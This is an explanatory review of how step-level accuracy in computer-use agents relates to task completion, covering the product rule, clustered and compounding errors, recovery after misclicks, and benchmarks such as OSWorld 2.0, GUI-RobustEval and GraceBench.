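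| Model | Step success, AgentNetBench | Recognised the end of the task, AgentNetBench | Task success, OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 41.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 50.5% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 80.0% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 44.3% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 55.7% | 29.7% |

Step success and task success rise together here, but not in proportion. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets two out of three steps right but completes fewer than one in twenty tasks. OpenAI CUA's step success rate is 6 percentage points higher, and it completes almost six times as many tasks.

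A power law describes a steep relation like this one, with live success proportional to step success raised to a fixed exponent. Fitting one to these five pairs gives an exponent of about 13, so a model that gets 1% more steps right, in relative terms, would complete roughly 13% more tasks. Long tasks would produce a steep curve even if nothing else differed between the models, because every extra step is another chance to fail.

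But the exponent depends mostly on the gap between two groups of models. The two general-purpose Qwen models complete almost no tasks live, while the three specialised agents complete about a quarter or slightly more. Among the specialised agents, offline and live scores are much less closely related. OpenCUA-7B is 2.1 points ahead of OpenAI CUA offline but 1.7 points behind it live.

One likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that they trained the OpenCUA models on recordings similar to those in AgentNetBench, with the same set of actions, so the benchmark suits these models. Another may be that OpenAI CUA is better at recognising when a task is finished. It did so 80.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B, but this affects only one step in each task and barely changes the average across steps.

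Live scores are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues ran OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, another of their models, on OSWorld 16 times with random sampling turned off and a limit of 50 steps. The starting conditions differed only in details such as the system date. The success rate for a single attempt was 20.1%, but the agent completed 38.6% of the tasks at least once. In a typical run, it therefore failed nearly half of the tasks it had shown it could complete. The team traced the differences to the agent taking different routes through a task, a forgotten click on "Save", network delays and occasional CAPTCHAs. Averaging over a few hundred tasks evens out much of this variation, but three full runs of OpenCUA-32B at 15 steps still ranged from 28.2% to 30.5%, a larger spread than the live gap between OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B.

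## Why small error rates can ruin long tasks

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will fail most tasks of 20 steps if a single wrong step ruins a task. The product rule gives its success rate:

task success = pⁿ = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Small differences in the success rate per step, *p*, matter more as the number of steps, *n*, grows.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
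|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% | about 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 74% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around to find the length *H* at which an agent's task success falls to a chosen level *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is about 14 steps if *p* is 95%, 69 steps if *p* is 99% and 693 steps if *p* is 99.9%. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point to step accuracy, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore find the rule encouraging as well as discouraging, because gains that look small on short tests can make a large difference on long tasks.

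The rule depends on four premises:

- The task needs every step to be right.
- The error rate is the same at every step.
- Errors are independent, so one error makes another neither more nor less likely.
- The agent never repairs an error.

The last premise fails whenever an agent notices a mistake and goes back. The other three also hold only in part, and their failures can make the estimate too high or too low.

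### When a wrong step doesn't matter

The rule works fairly well when a test requires every step to match a recording. BacktrackAgent chose the right location in 84.9% of steps, and tasks averaged 4.8 steps. The rule predicts that the agent would get every location right in 46% of tasks, and the actual figure was 43.3%.

But the rule can greatly underestimate success on live tasks. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched the recorded action in 54.5% of offline steps. Under the rule, that implies a success rate of about 5% on five-step tasks, yet the model completed 52% of the live tasks in AndroidWorld. To reach 52% over five steps, the rule would require it to get 88% of steps right.

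The two scores come from different tasks, but easier tasks alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The offline score is also the wrong value for *p*, because *p* is how often a step leaves the task on track to succeed, and the offline score measures how often a step matches the recording.

The right value for *n* is also unclear. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated versions of 17 popular phone apps, and scored only the outcome. When agents succeeded, they took on average 2.15 times as many actions as the human reference. At that ratio, a task that takes a person 10 steps would take an agent 21 or 22. With a *p* of 95%, the rule gives a success rate of 60% for 10 steps and about 33% for 21 or 22. Many of the extra actions were presumably detours or corrections that the task itself didn't need.

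*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) provides another hint that agents can skip steps. The benchmark divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether an agent meets them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which checks only the end result. If tasks needed every subgoal, an agent couldn't complete a larger share of tasks than of subgoals. The comparison is rough, since the judges make some mistakes and the two sets of tasks may not be identical.

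### Errors that cluster in hard tasks

Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average is 95%, the same as before. For tasks of 20 steps, its success rate is:

½ × 1.00²⁰ + ½ × 0.90²⁰ = 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56

The agent completes 56% of its tasks, more than the 36% the product rule predicts, because its errors cluster in tasks that would have failed anyway. The gap grows with task length. At 100 steps, the agent completes half of its tasks, while the rule predicts 0.6%. Whenever tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, applying the rule to the average step score underestimates the completion rate.

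The 56% figure is then misleading for a user, because the agent completes every easy task but only 12% of the hard ones. Its reliability depends mostly on which kind of task the user has.

AppSim-Bench shows that failures cluster in particular tasks. All 19 agents failed the same 159 of the 557 tasks (28.55%). If each agent's failures had been spread randomly over the tasks, the expected number of tasks that all 19 failed would be less than one. Length explains some of this overlap, because longer tasks are harder for every agent. A few tasks may also have faults that make them impossible to complete.

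### How one mistake leads to others

Errors can also cluster within a single task. A wrong click can lead to a screen unlike any in the training recordings, where a second mistake is more likely, as Lin and colleagues argued about ShowUI.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much an agent's mistakes can add up in the worst case. Suppose an agent has learned from an expert and makes a mistake with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert encounters. If mistakes never affected later steps, the agent would make *εT* mistakes on average in a task of *T* steps. But after the first mistake, the agent may be in a situation that the expert never reached, and *ε* doesn't measure its error rate there.

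In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs *T*, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on. Since the chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most *ε*, the expected cost is at most:

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the expected number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell state the bound in a slightly looser form, as the expert's own cost plus *εT²*, where *ε* is the error rate per step and *T* is the number of steps. With a 1% error rate, isolated mistakes would produce an average of 0.2 wrong steps in a 20-step task and 0.4 in a 40-step task. In the worst case, the averages are about 2.0 and 7.2, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps.

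The bound describes a worst case that usually doesn't happen. Many wrong clicks only open a menu or do nothing, and the agent may know how to continue from there. Training in a live environment also gives an agent practice on the screens its own mistakes lead to.

These cascades undermine the product rule less than one might expect, because the rule already counts a task as failed after the first error. It only requires the chance of an error at each step when all earlier steps were correct. Offline tests try to measure this chance by always returning the agent to the recorded path. Later errors still matter because they reduce partial progress and make the task harder to rescue.

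Feng and colleagues found that about a fifth of all runs used up the limit of 50 steps, and only 9 of these 2,036 runs succeeded. In 83% of them, the agent repeated the same action at least three times in a row, and in 66% at least five times. Some of the repetition may have been reasonable, since scrolling through a long list requires repeating the same action. But with so few successes, most of these agents were probably stuck, and a stuck agent's errors are far from independent.

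### Models misled by their own mistakes

A mistake also stays in the text that the model receives at later steps. Sinha and colleagues studied the effect with an adding task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

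All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had an 86% chance. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong.

Two things could have lowered accuracy: the input gets longer with every turn, and it contains more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong.

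Larger models mostly overcame the problem of length, but not the effect of their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training teaches language models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. One explanation is that reinforcement learning had taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single response and be right at least 80% of the time, which by the product rule implies about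 99.99% accuracy per number.

An adding task has no screen, so these results apply only partly to computer use. The team also reports the effect in agents doing text-based household tasks and online shopping. Past mistakes may do little to mislead current computer-use agents that reason at every step. However, a wrong click can also change the file or page, and that damage remains however carefully the agent reasons afterwards.

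### How success falls with task length

Qu and colleagues found that step accuracy in phone tasks declined gradually, with no sudden drop. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking got worse fairly steadily from about the fifth step, while two specialised agents stayed comparatively stable for much longer. The models received the recorded screenshot at every step, so the decline can't come from screens produced by their own mistakes. The team suggests that it comes from a mix of problems with memory, search and planning.

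On live tasks, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. Feng and colleagues grouped AppSim-Bench's tasks by the number of steps in the human reference, and all 19 agents did worse in each longer group. The table shows three of these agents, along with the product rule's predictions for the longer groups. The predictions start from each agent's result on the shortest tasks and assume that the groups average 4, 8 and 15 steps.

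| Agent | Up to 5 steps | 6–10 steps | Rule's prediction | 11 or more steps | Rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 31.4% | 19% | 14.1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 54.3% | 35% | 28.2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 52.9% | 32% | 33.3% | 12% |

GPT-5 succeeds on the longest tasks a third as often as on the shortest, but the rule predicts a far steeper fall. Its results imply a per-step success rate of 81% on the shortest tasks and 88% on the longest. Longer tasks are unlikely to have easier steps, so something else must be causing failures on the short ones.

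Clustering would produce this pattern. An agent that misunderstands a request, or doesn't know how an app works, can fail a four-step task as easily as a fifteen-step one. Such failures lower the success rate for short tasks but are weak evidence of how much risk each extra step adds. A decline like GPT-5's therefore neither proves nor rules out that agents make more errors per step as a task goes on.

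### Half the progress, a fifth of the tasks

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents get before they fail. The benchmark has 181 office tasks on Windows, 78% of which involve more than one application. Each task has five checkpoints on average, such as having the right file open. A vision-language model judges whether the agent reached each checkpoint and whether the final result is correct.

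The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash with both screenshots and the accessibility tree, passed 50.3% of the checkpoints but completed only 20.4% of the tasks. The completion rate includes 12 impossible tasks that the agent should have declined, but leaving them out changes it by less than half a percentage point.

A constant error rate can produce most of this gap. Suppose every task has five checkpoints that the agent must pass in order. If it has a 78% chance of passing each one it reaches, it will pass an average of 50% of the checkpoints and complete 29% of the tasks. The actual completion rate of 20.4% is lower, so either the later parts of a task are harder or the final check is stricter than the checkpoints.

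Another of the paper's results suggests that the risk of failure does rise as a task goes on. Li and colleagues gave agents only screenshots, set them tasks involving several applications, and recorded the first checkpoint that each run failed. Gemini 3 Flash failed first at checkpoint 1 in 23.1% of runs, at checkpoint 2 in 26.2% and at checkpoint 3 in 21.5%. The team concludes that agents typically fail early, but the failure rate among runs still on track increased at each of these checkpoints. Of the runs that passed the first, 34% failed at the second, and of those that passed both, 42% failed at the third.

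The step limit may explain part of this increase. Tasks that follow a fixed sequence across several applications need at least 18 actions on average, and the agent was allowed 25. Tasks that also require decisions along the way need at least 28 on average, and the agent was allowed 40. An agent that takes as many extra steps as those in AppSim-Bench would often reach the limit without making any fatal mistake.

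The kind of task matters as well as its length. Li and colleagues compared tasks in one application with tasks in several, choosing examples that needed about 11 actions in both cases. The completion rate was 46.2% for tasks in one application and 14.3% for tasks in several. By the product rule, these rates correspond to about 93% and 84% success per step. The comparison rests on few examples, since the first group can only have contained 13 or 26 tasks, judging by its percentage.

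### From 30 calls to several hundred

The most striking drop in success is between two versions of the same benchmark. Tasks in the original OSWorld are short, taking a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 tool calls (requests to perform an action, such as a click or a command). Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in its corrected version, OSWorld-Verified.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, compares them with bank charges and looks up employee details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive while it works and change what it has to claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, who is played by a language model.

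The benchmark runs its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that every attempt starts from the same state. Software then compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Most checks are fixed rules, and a language model's judgement accounts for 11.5% of the total score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks that earn the full score, and partial accuracy as the average score over all tasks.

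The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The table shows the success rate per call that the product rule implies for several agents. "Batched" means the model could send several calls at once before it received a new screenshot.

| Benchmark and agent | Calls per task | Tasks completed | Implied success per call |
|---|---|---|---|
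| OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 | about 30 | 83.5% | 99.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 318 | 13.9% | 99.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 191 | 18.5% | 99.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 482 | 20.6% | 99.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5, batched | 150 | 13.0% | 98.6% |

The first two rows suggest that length alone could explain the collapse. Even if calls were no harder in longer tasks, an agent that succeeds on 99.4% of calls would complete about 84% of tasks with 30 calls and 15% of tasks with 318.

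But the rows belong to two different models, and the match disappears when we compare runs of the same model. At 99.4% per call, Opus 4.8 should complete 32% of tasks with 191 calls and 6% with 482. It completed 18.5% with 191 calls and 20.6% with 482. Its completion rate was slightly higher with more calls, so calls don't all add the same risk. Some calls check earlier work, and batching also means fewer looks at the screen. The average call counts also include failed runs, in which an agent may keep making calls long after its decisive mistake.

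These rates also don't measure click accuracy, because only 27.4% of the actions in the paper's analysis were clicks, and almost as many were terminal commands.

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are also harder for reasons other than length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, far below the scores on the original benchmark. Of the tasks that should take less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, with an average partial score below 30%, and only 11% were easy. In one example, a booking website has a pop-up that keeps moving. A person can close it easily, but by the time an agent has processed the screenshot and clicked, the button has moved.

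Models still did worse on the longer tasks within the benchmark. None of the models in the paper's comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks lasting between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. The benchmark has only 108 tasks, so each of these groups is small, and a score of zero doesn't mean the models can't complete such tasks. The longest tasks may also be the most complicated, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the decline is due to the number of steps.

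### Scores since June 2026

The original OSWorld is close to solved. A Hangzhou company's agent reached 90.2% in August 2026, according to the local news report *杭州AI团队登顶全球权威测试榜单* (沈, 2026). The record in May was 83.6%.

Reported scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen much faster, but it's hard to tell by how much. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) gives scores of 73% for Simular's agent Sai, 70.57% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The article calls Sai's score a success rate. If it is, agents went from completing a fifth of the tasks to almost three quarters in about two months.

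The August figures are more likely partial scores. Opus 4.8 already had a partial score of 54.8% in June, so 70.57% for its successor would be a large but ordinary improvement. Developers do report both measures, and a review of Claude Fable 5.1 by Vellum, a software company, notes that the model's OSWorld 2.0 results come in two forms. If the August figures are partial scores, the share of tasks that agents complete from start to finish could still be far lower, as it was in June.

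## What happens after a wrong click

Under the plain product rule, one wrong step fails the whole task. But when people misclick, they usually close the wrong menu and carry on. Whether an agent can recover this way depends on what the click changed and whether the next screenshot shows the change.

### Four kinds of consequence

| Consequence | Example | What the next screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|
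| No effect | The click lands on the background beside the Save button | The same screen as before |
| Visible detour | The click opens the wrong menu | An unexpected menu |
| Silent change | In the budget task's last dialog, the click hits the wrong file format | The spreadsheet, looking just as it should |
| Irreversible act | The click hits "Pay now" | A confirmation, after the payment has gone through |

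A click without effect wastes only a step if the agent notices, but the agent may assume the click worked. If a click misses the text field it was meant to activate, the text the agent types next isn't entered. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) gives typing without first activating the field as an example of a mistake that leaves the screen unchanged. Clicks without effect may be the minority of wrong clicks, since Zhang and colleagues found in the ConClick study that most wrong clicks land on another element.

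Seeing the result of a wrong click helps an agent only if it recognises that it has gone off course. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was trying to install an extension from a local file. It meant to click the Extensions icon but opened the File menu instead, looked for the install command there, and ended up opening the file as an ordinary document.

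Even a careful look at the new screenshot may not reveal a silent change. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that a hidden settings file can change while the screen stays identical. They therefore don't accept a matching screenshot as proof that an agent has undone a mistake, and also replay the remaining actions of an earlier successful attempt to check that the task still succeeds.

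Some actions fall between reversible and irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a notification sent by mistake. The agent can't unsend it, but it can send a cancellation.

### Adding repair to the product rule

Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *r* the chance that the agent repairs it. A step ends well if the agent makes no error, with probability 1 − *e*, or if it makes one and repairs it, with probability *e* × *r*. Over *n* steps, this gives:

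task success = (1 − e + e × r)ⁿ = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps and repairs none of them completes 36% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the completion rate rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. By this formula, repairing four out of five errors raises the completion rate as much as avoiding them would.

Avoiding wrong clicks is better than repairing them, because repairs take extra steps. Closing a wrong menu and clicking again takes two steps, and either can go wrong. A late repair may mean redoing everything since the error, and the agent can reach its step limit before finishing the task.

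The formula also leaves out errors that no agent can repair. Suppose a tenth of all errors are irreversible and the agent repairs 80% of the rest. Then *r* is 72%, and the completion rate drops from 82% to 75%. That difference understates the harm, because an agent that fails after sending a mistaken payment does more harm than one that merely stops.

Finally, the formula uses the same *r* for every error, however long it has gone unnoticed.

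### Taking over after a mistake

Bu and colleagues' benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, published in May 2026, tests how repair depends on delay and on the type of error. It has 1,216 test cases, which come from real failures:

1. Experts went through about 1,500 failed attempts by 12 agents at OSWorld tasks. They marked the step that caused each failure, sorted the errors into 11 types and corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes.
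2. Software replays the attempt up to an error depth of 0, 1, 3 or 5.
3. The agent under test takes over, with the replayed steps as its history, and tries to finish the task. The limit is 50 steps, including the replayed ones.

Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two ways. When they explain how they built the benchmark, they say the software replays the wrong step and then *d* more steps, so at depth 0 the agent would take over right after the error. But their description of the experiments and their appendix both define depth 0 as a verified correct beginning without the error. Under that definition, the score at depth 0 is a baseline for how well the agent does before anything has gone wrong.

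| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

If depth 0 is a baseline, dividing the later scores by it gives a rough estimate of *r*. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, this estimate is 84% at depth 1 and 61% at depth 5. With a 5% error rate and 20 steps, the formula gives completion rates of 85% and 67%, so a four-step delay lowers the completion rate by 18 points. If depth 0 is not a baseline, *r* cannot be estimated this way, but success still falls by 12.6 points between depths 1 and 5.

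Bu and colleagues think the decline comes from the environment drifting further from the goal and from the misleading history.

The last column shows how often the agent's first thought after taking over mentioned the error. A model judged this, and it agreed with human judges in at least 96% of the cases they checked. Agents that notice the error a few steps later are not counted, so the true rates are probably higher. An agent can also notice an error and still fail to repair it. Adding a separate grounder to GPT 5.1 barely changed how often it noticed errors but more than doubled its success rate.

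### Which mistakes are hardest to repair

The next table shows how often five strong agents completed the task after each type of error, averaged over all depths.

| Type of error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Typing error | 45.4% |
| Wrong interface element | 43.1% |
| Action without effect | 42.6% |
| Imprecise click or drag | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step | 28.6% |
| Wrong shortcut or command | 23.1% |
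| Lack of knowledge | 22.9% |
| Wrong value or option | 22.8% |
| Misunderstood the task | 16.7% |
| Wrong file, cell range or slide | 12.7% |
| Failed to stop | 11.1% |

Low-level execution errors, including misplaced clicks, are the easiest to repair. Errors in planning, or in judging how far the task has progressed, are much harder. Part of this difference may be because planning errors happen in harder tasks, which agents would fail more often anyway. Still, a misplaced click should be less likely to make a task fail than a bad plan.

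But agents recovered less often from imprecise clicks than from clicks on the wrong element. One reason may be that an agent that can't place a click precisely will miss again when it retries. In one of the benchmark's cases, an agent trying to set double line spacing kept clicking the buttons next to the right one.

How hard a wrong click is to repair also depends on what it changes. An imprecise click may be why the budget agent overwrites the electricity bill, but the result is an edit to the wrong cell, which is among the hardest types of error to repair. Nothing on the screen looks broken, and the agent has to remember which row it meant to change.

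Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, found a similar pattern in longer tasks. They had six agents resume their own failed attempts right after the decisive error. Without help, the agents recovered from 28% of execution errors, such as misclicks and typos, but from none of the planning errors. Telling them that something had gone wrong, or even where, produced no net gain for execution errors. Hu and colleagues explain that a misclick leaves a visible trace, so agents either fix it on the spot or fail whatever hint they get. After a flawed plan, every screen still looks plausible, and naming the faulty step mainly helped agents recover from planning errors.

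The study also tested much longer delays. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 29% of cases right after the error and in 18% at a depth of 20. At a depth of 25, none of the six agents recovered. By then, the agent's input, which held only the 20 most recent screenshots, no longer included the one of the error. That may well be why they failed, but Claude's result at that depth comes from only seven cases.

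Both benchmarks probably understate how often agents repair an ordinary misclick. They contain only errors from failed attempts, so they leave out cases where an agent opened the wrong menu, closed it immediately and went on to complete the task.

### Checking each action afterwards

One remedy is to check every action as soon as its result is visible. BacktrackAgent, the phone agent by Wu and colleagues, does this in four stages:

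1. The generator proposes an action, and the software carries it out.
2. The verifier, a set of fixed rules, checks that the action was valid and that the page changed.
3. The judger, a trained model, compares the pages before and after and decides whether the action helped with the task.
4. If either check fails, the agent goes back to the earlier page, and the reflector, another trained model, proposes a different action.

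The cycle repeats until an action passes or the agent reaches its retry limit. The verifier is meant to detect clicks that have no effect, and the judger is meant to detect detours.

Checking and backtracking raised task success on Mobile3M from 48.5% to 54.1%. Removing the judger lowered success by 5.3 points, while removing the verifier lowered it by only 0.5, because a well-trained agent seldom produces invalid actions.

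The gain is modest because most errors went uncorrected. The checks caught 44% of the wrong actions, and the reflector corrected 28% of those, so the agent repaired 12% of its errors. It also replaced some correct actions after false alarms, which reduced the net repair rate to about 8%.

Even so, the repair formula fits the measured gain well. With an error rate of 19.5% and 4.8 steps per task, an *r* of 8% should raise the share of tasks with no wrong actions from 35% to 39%. The measured share rose by almost the same amount, from 29.6% to 33.5%.

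The checks roughly halve the agent's speed. They also depend on the action's actual result. When Wu and colleagues gave the checks only the page from before the action, with the planned action drawn on it, task success rose by just 0.7 points. But a check that needs the result comes too late to stop a payment.

Changes that are hard to see are a problem here too. BacktrackAgent was 1.6 to 2 points less accurate on typing actions than ReachAgent, which has no such checks. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to how little the page changes after typing.

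Going back is also easier on Mobile3M's recorded pages than in ordinary software, where an agent may have to find its own way back. Bang and colleagues note that a browser's back button works only on the web, and that resetting a live website or operating system is often impossible. But going back is worth the effort. When they let one agent retry tasks it had failed, resuming from partway through the failed attempt worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had few retries.

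### Training on recoveries

The other remedy is to train the agent itself to recover. Bu and colleagues found that existing training data contains mostly simple execution errors or mistakes that people make, which differ from the errors of models. Their method, RoTS, has agents produce their own mistakes and then the corrections. For each of 20,000 tasks, an agent makes four attempts, and the software extends them in 32 rounds:

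- On a successful attempt, it returns to a point where the agent is likely to choose wrongly and lets it continue from there. This produces new mistakes.
- On a failed attempt, it returns to the error and has a model continue with advice drawn from neighbouring attempts. This produces recoveries.

In one example, an agent finished its task but then removed English from a computer's list of languages. Two steps later, the recovery model received advice to restore English and did so.

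The team filtered out wrong steps, then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 800,000 single steps. In a tenth of these steps, the agent recognises an error and corrects it. The larger model, RoTS-32B, completed 33.2% of tasks at depth 5, compared with 25.9% for OpenCUA-32B, a model of the same size. On OSWorld-Verified, RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of tasks and OpenCUA-32B completed 34.1%.

Those two models differ in all their training data, so smaller experiments isolate the effect of recoveries better. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 100,000 steps, with and without recoveries. Including recoveries raised its success rate after errors from 12.1% to 22.1% and its OSWorld-Verified score from 18.5% to 21.4%.

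The model also recovered better when it learned from agents' mistakes rather than people's. Its success rate after errors rose only from 10.4% to 11.5% when a dataset of human demonstrations included people's corrections of their own errors. It rose to 19.5% when the dataset included corrections of agents' errors instead.

When recoveries made up 30% of the training steps, the score on OSWorld-Verified fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recoveries. Even the final model sometimes tries to correct mistakes it hasn't made. While looking for discounted shirts, it mistook a half-loaded page for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from there.

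Hu and colleagues confirmed the benefit with a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. After training on recoveries, the model could rescue 10.3% of its own failures, up from 0.35%. A similar amount of training on flawless demonstrations improved its ordinary task success but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Neither version recovered from any error at a depth of 20 or more.

### Stable and lucky success

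An agent can complete a task without having been in control throughout. Zhang, Liang and colleagues introduced GraceBench in *How GUI Agents Fail* (October 2026) to examine the agent's path as well as the result. They mapped the screens of 10 phone apps, then had 11 models attempt 169 tasks, each with a short and a detailed instruction. The map includes alternative routes, so a step counts as a deviation only if it leaves every route the map allows for the task.

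The models succeeded in 1,294 of 3,718 runs, and 51% of the successful runs contained a deviation or a loop. Not all of these successes were luck, since an agent that opens the wrong menu and then closes it has corrected its own mistake. Agents with this skill score higher under the repair formula.

Among comparable runs, agents completed 25.9% of tasks when they got back on a valid route within three actions of their first deviation, and 12.7% when they didn't. Mild errors are easier to recover from, which could explain part of the difference. Even in the 1,301 runs where the agent returned from every deviation, only 31% succeeded.

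GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9%, but it returned from only 56–58% of its deviations, the lowest share of any model. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B returned from more than 80% and succeeded in at most 24% of runs. In the formula's terms, GPT-5.6 Sol's low *e* made up for its low *r*. It strayed far less often, and its few deviations may have been harder to undo.

GraceBench excludes payments, orders and changes to accounts, so its detours are safer than those in ordinary use. An agent can also pass the final check even if its detour damaged something else. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, therefore scores task success separately from whether the agent corrected its error, left protected data alone and told the user.

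Repeating a task also helps show whether an agent succeeded by luck. Across Bu and colleagues' four runs, OpenCUA-32B completed an average of 34.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but it completed only 15.5% of them every time. For RoTS-32B, the figures were 47.4% and 33.8%. The second figure matters more to someone who has an agent update the rent every month.

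## How much task failure comes from grounding

When the budget agent fails to raise the March rent, it may have misplaced a click, made a bad plan or misread a number. Researchers disagree about which matters most. Xie and colleagues, who built the JEDI grounding models, call grounding a critical bottleneck, and adding one of their models to an agent more than doubled the share of desktop tasks it completed. Others argue that planning and keeping track of progress now matter more, because misplaced clicks cause only a minority of the failures in recent audits. Still others think agents should click as little as possible, since code that edits the spreadsheet directly can't misclick and often costs less to run.

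### Changing only the grounder

The cleanest way to test how much grounding matters is to change only the grounder and keep the same planner, the model that decides what to do at each step. Both versions of the agent attempt the same tasks. If the agent completes more tasks with the new grounder, the difference shows how many failures better grounding can prevent.

In 2024, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* tested an agent with near-perfect grounding by having a person do the grounding. GPT-4V looked at a live website and described its next action in words, and the person worked out which element it meant. The agent completed 51.1% of 90 tasks this way, compared with 37.8% using the best automatic method, in which GPT-4V picked the element from a text list. Better grounding therefore fixed about 12 of the automatic method's 56 failures, or 21%. The other 44 tasks still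 failed when a person identified the elements.

Grounding errors may still have occurred in more than a fifth of the failures. Suppose a task succeeds only if planning and grounding both go well, and the two fail independently. Planning then succeeds in 51.1% of tasks, and the automatic grounder must succeed in:

37.8 / 51.1 = 74%

Grounding goes wrong in the other 26% of tasks, which make up 42% of all failures. But about half of those tasks would have failed anyway because of a bad plan. By the same reasoning, perfect planning with the automatic grounder would have raised the completion rate to 74%, a much larger gain than perfect grounding gave.

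Later experiments used trained grounding models instead of people. Several of the results come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which republishes scores checked by OSWorld's maintainers, a research group called XLANG. OSWorld-Verified is the version of the test in which XLANG fixed more than 300 problems. The table's last column gives the drop in failures as a share of the original failures.

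| Planner | Test | Old grounder | New grounder | Tasks completed | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 90 live web tasks | Choice from a text list | A person | 37.8% → 51.1% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | OSWorld, 15 steps | Aguvis-72B | JEDI-7B | 17.0% → 22.7% | 7% |
| o3 | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps | o3 itself | JEDI-7B | 23.0% → 51.0% | 36% |
| o3 | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps | JEDI-7B | GTA1 | 51.0% → 53.1% | 4% |
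| GPT 5.1 | GUI-RobustEval, depth 0 | GPT 5.1 itself | JEDI-7B | 23.4% → 55.8% | 42% |

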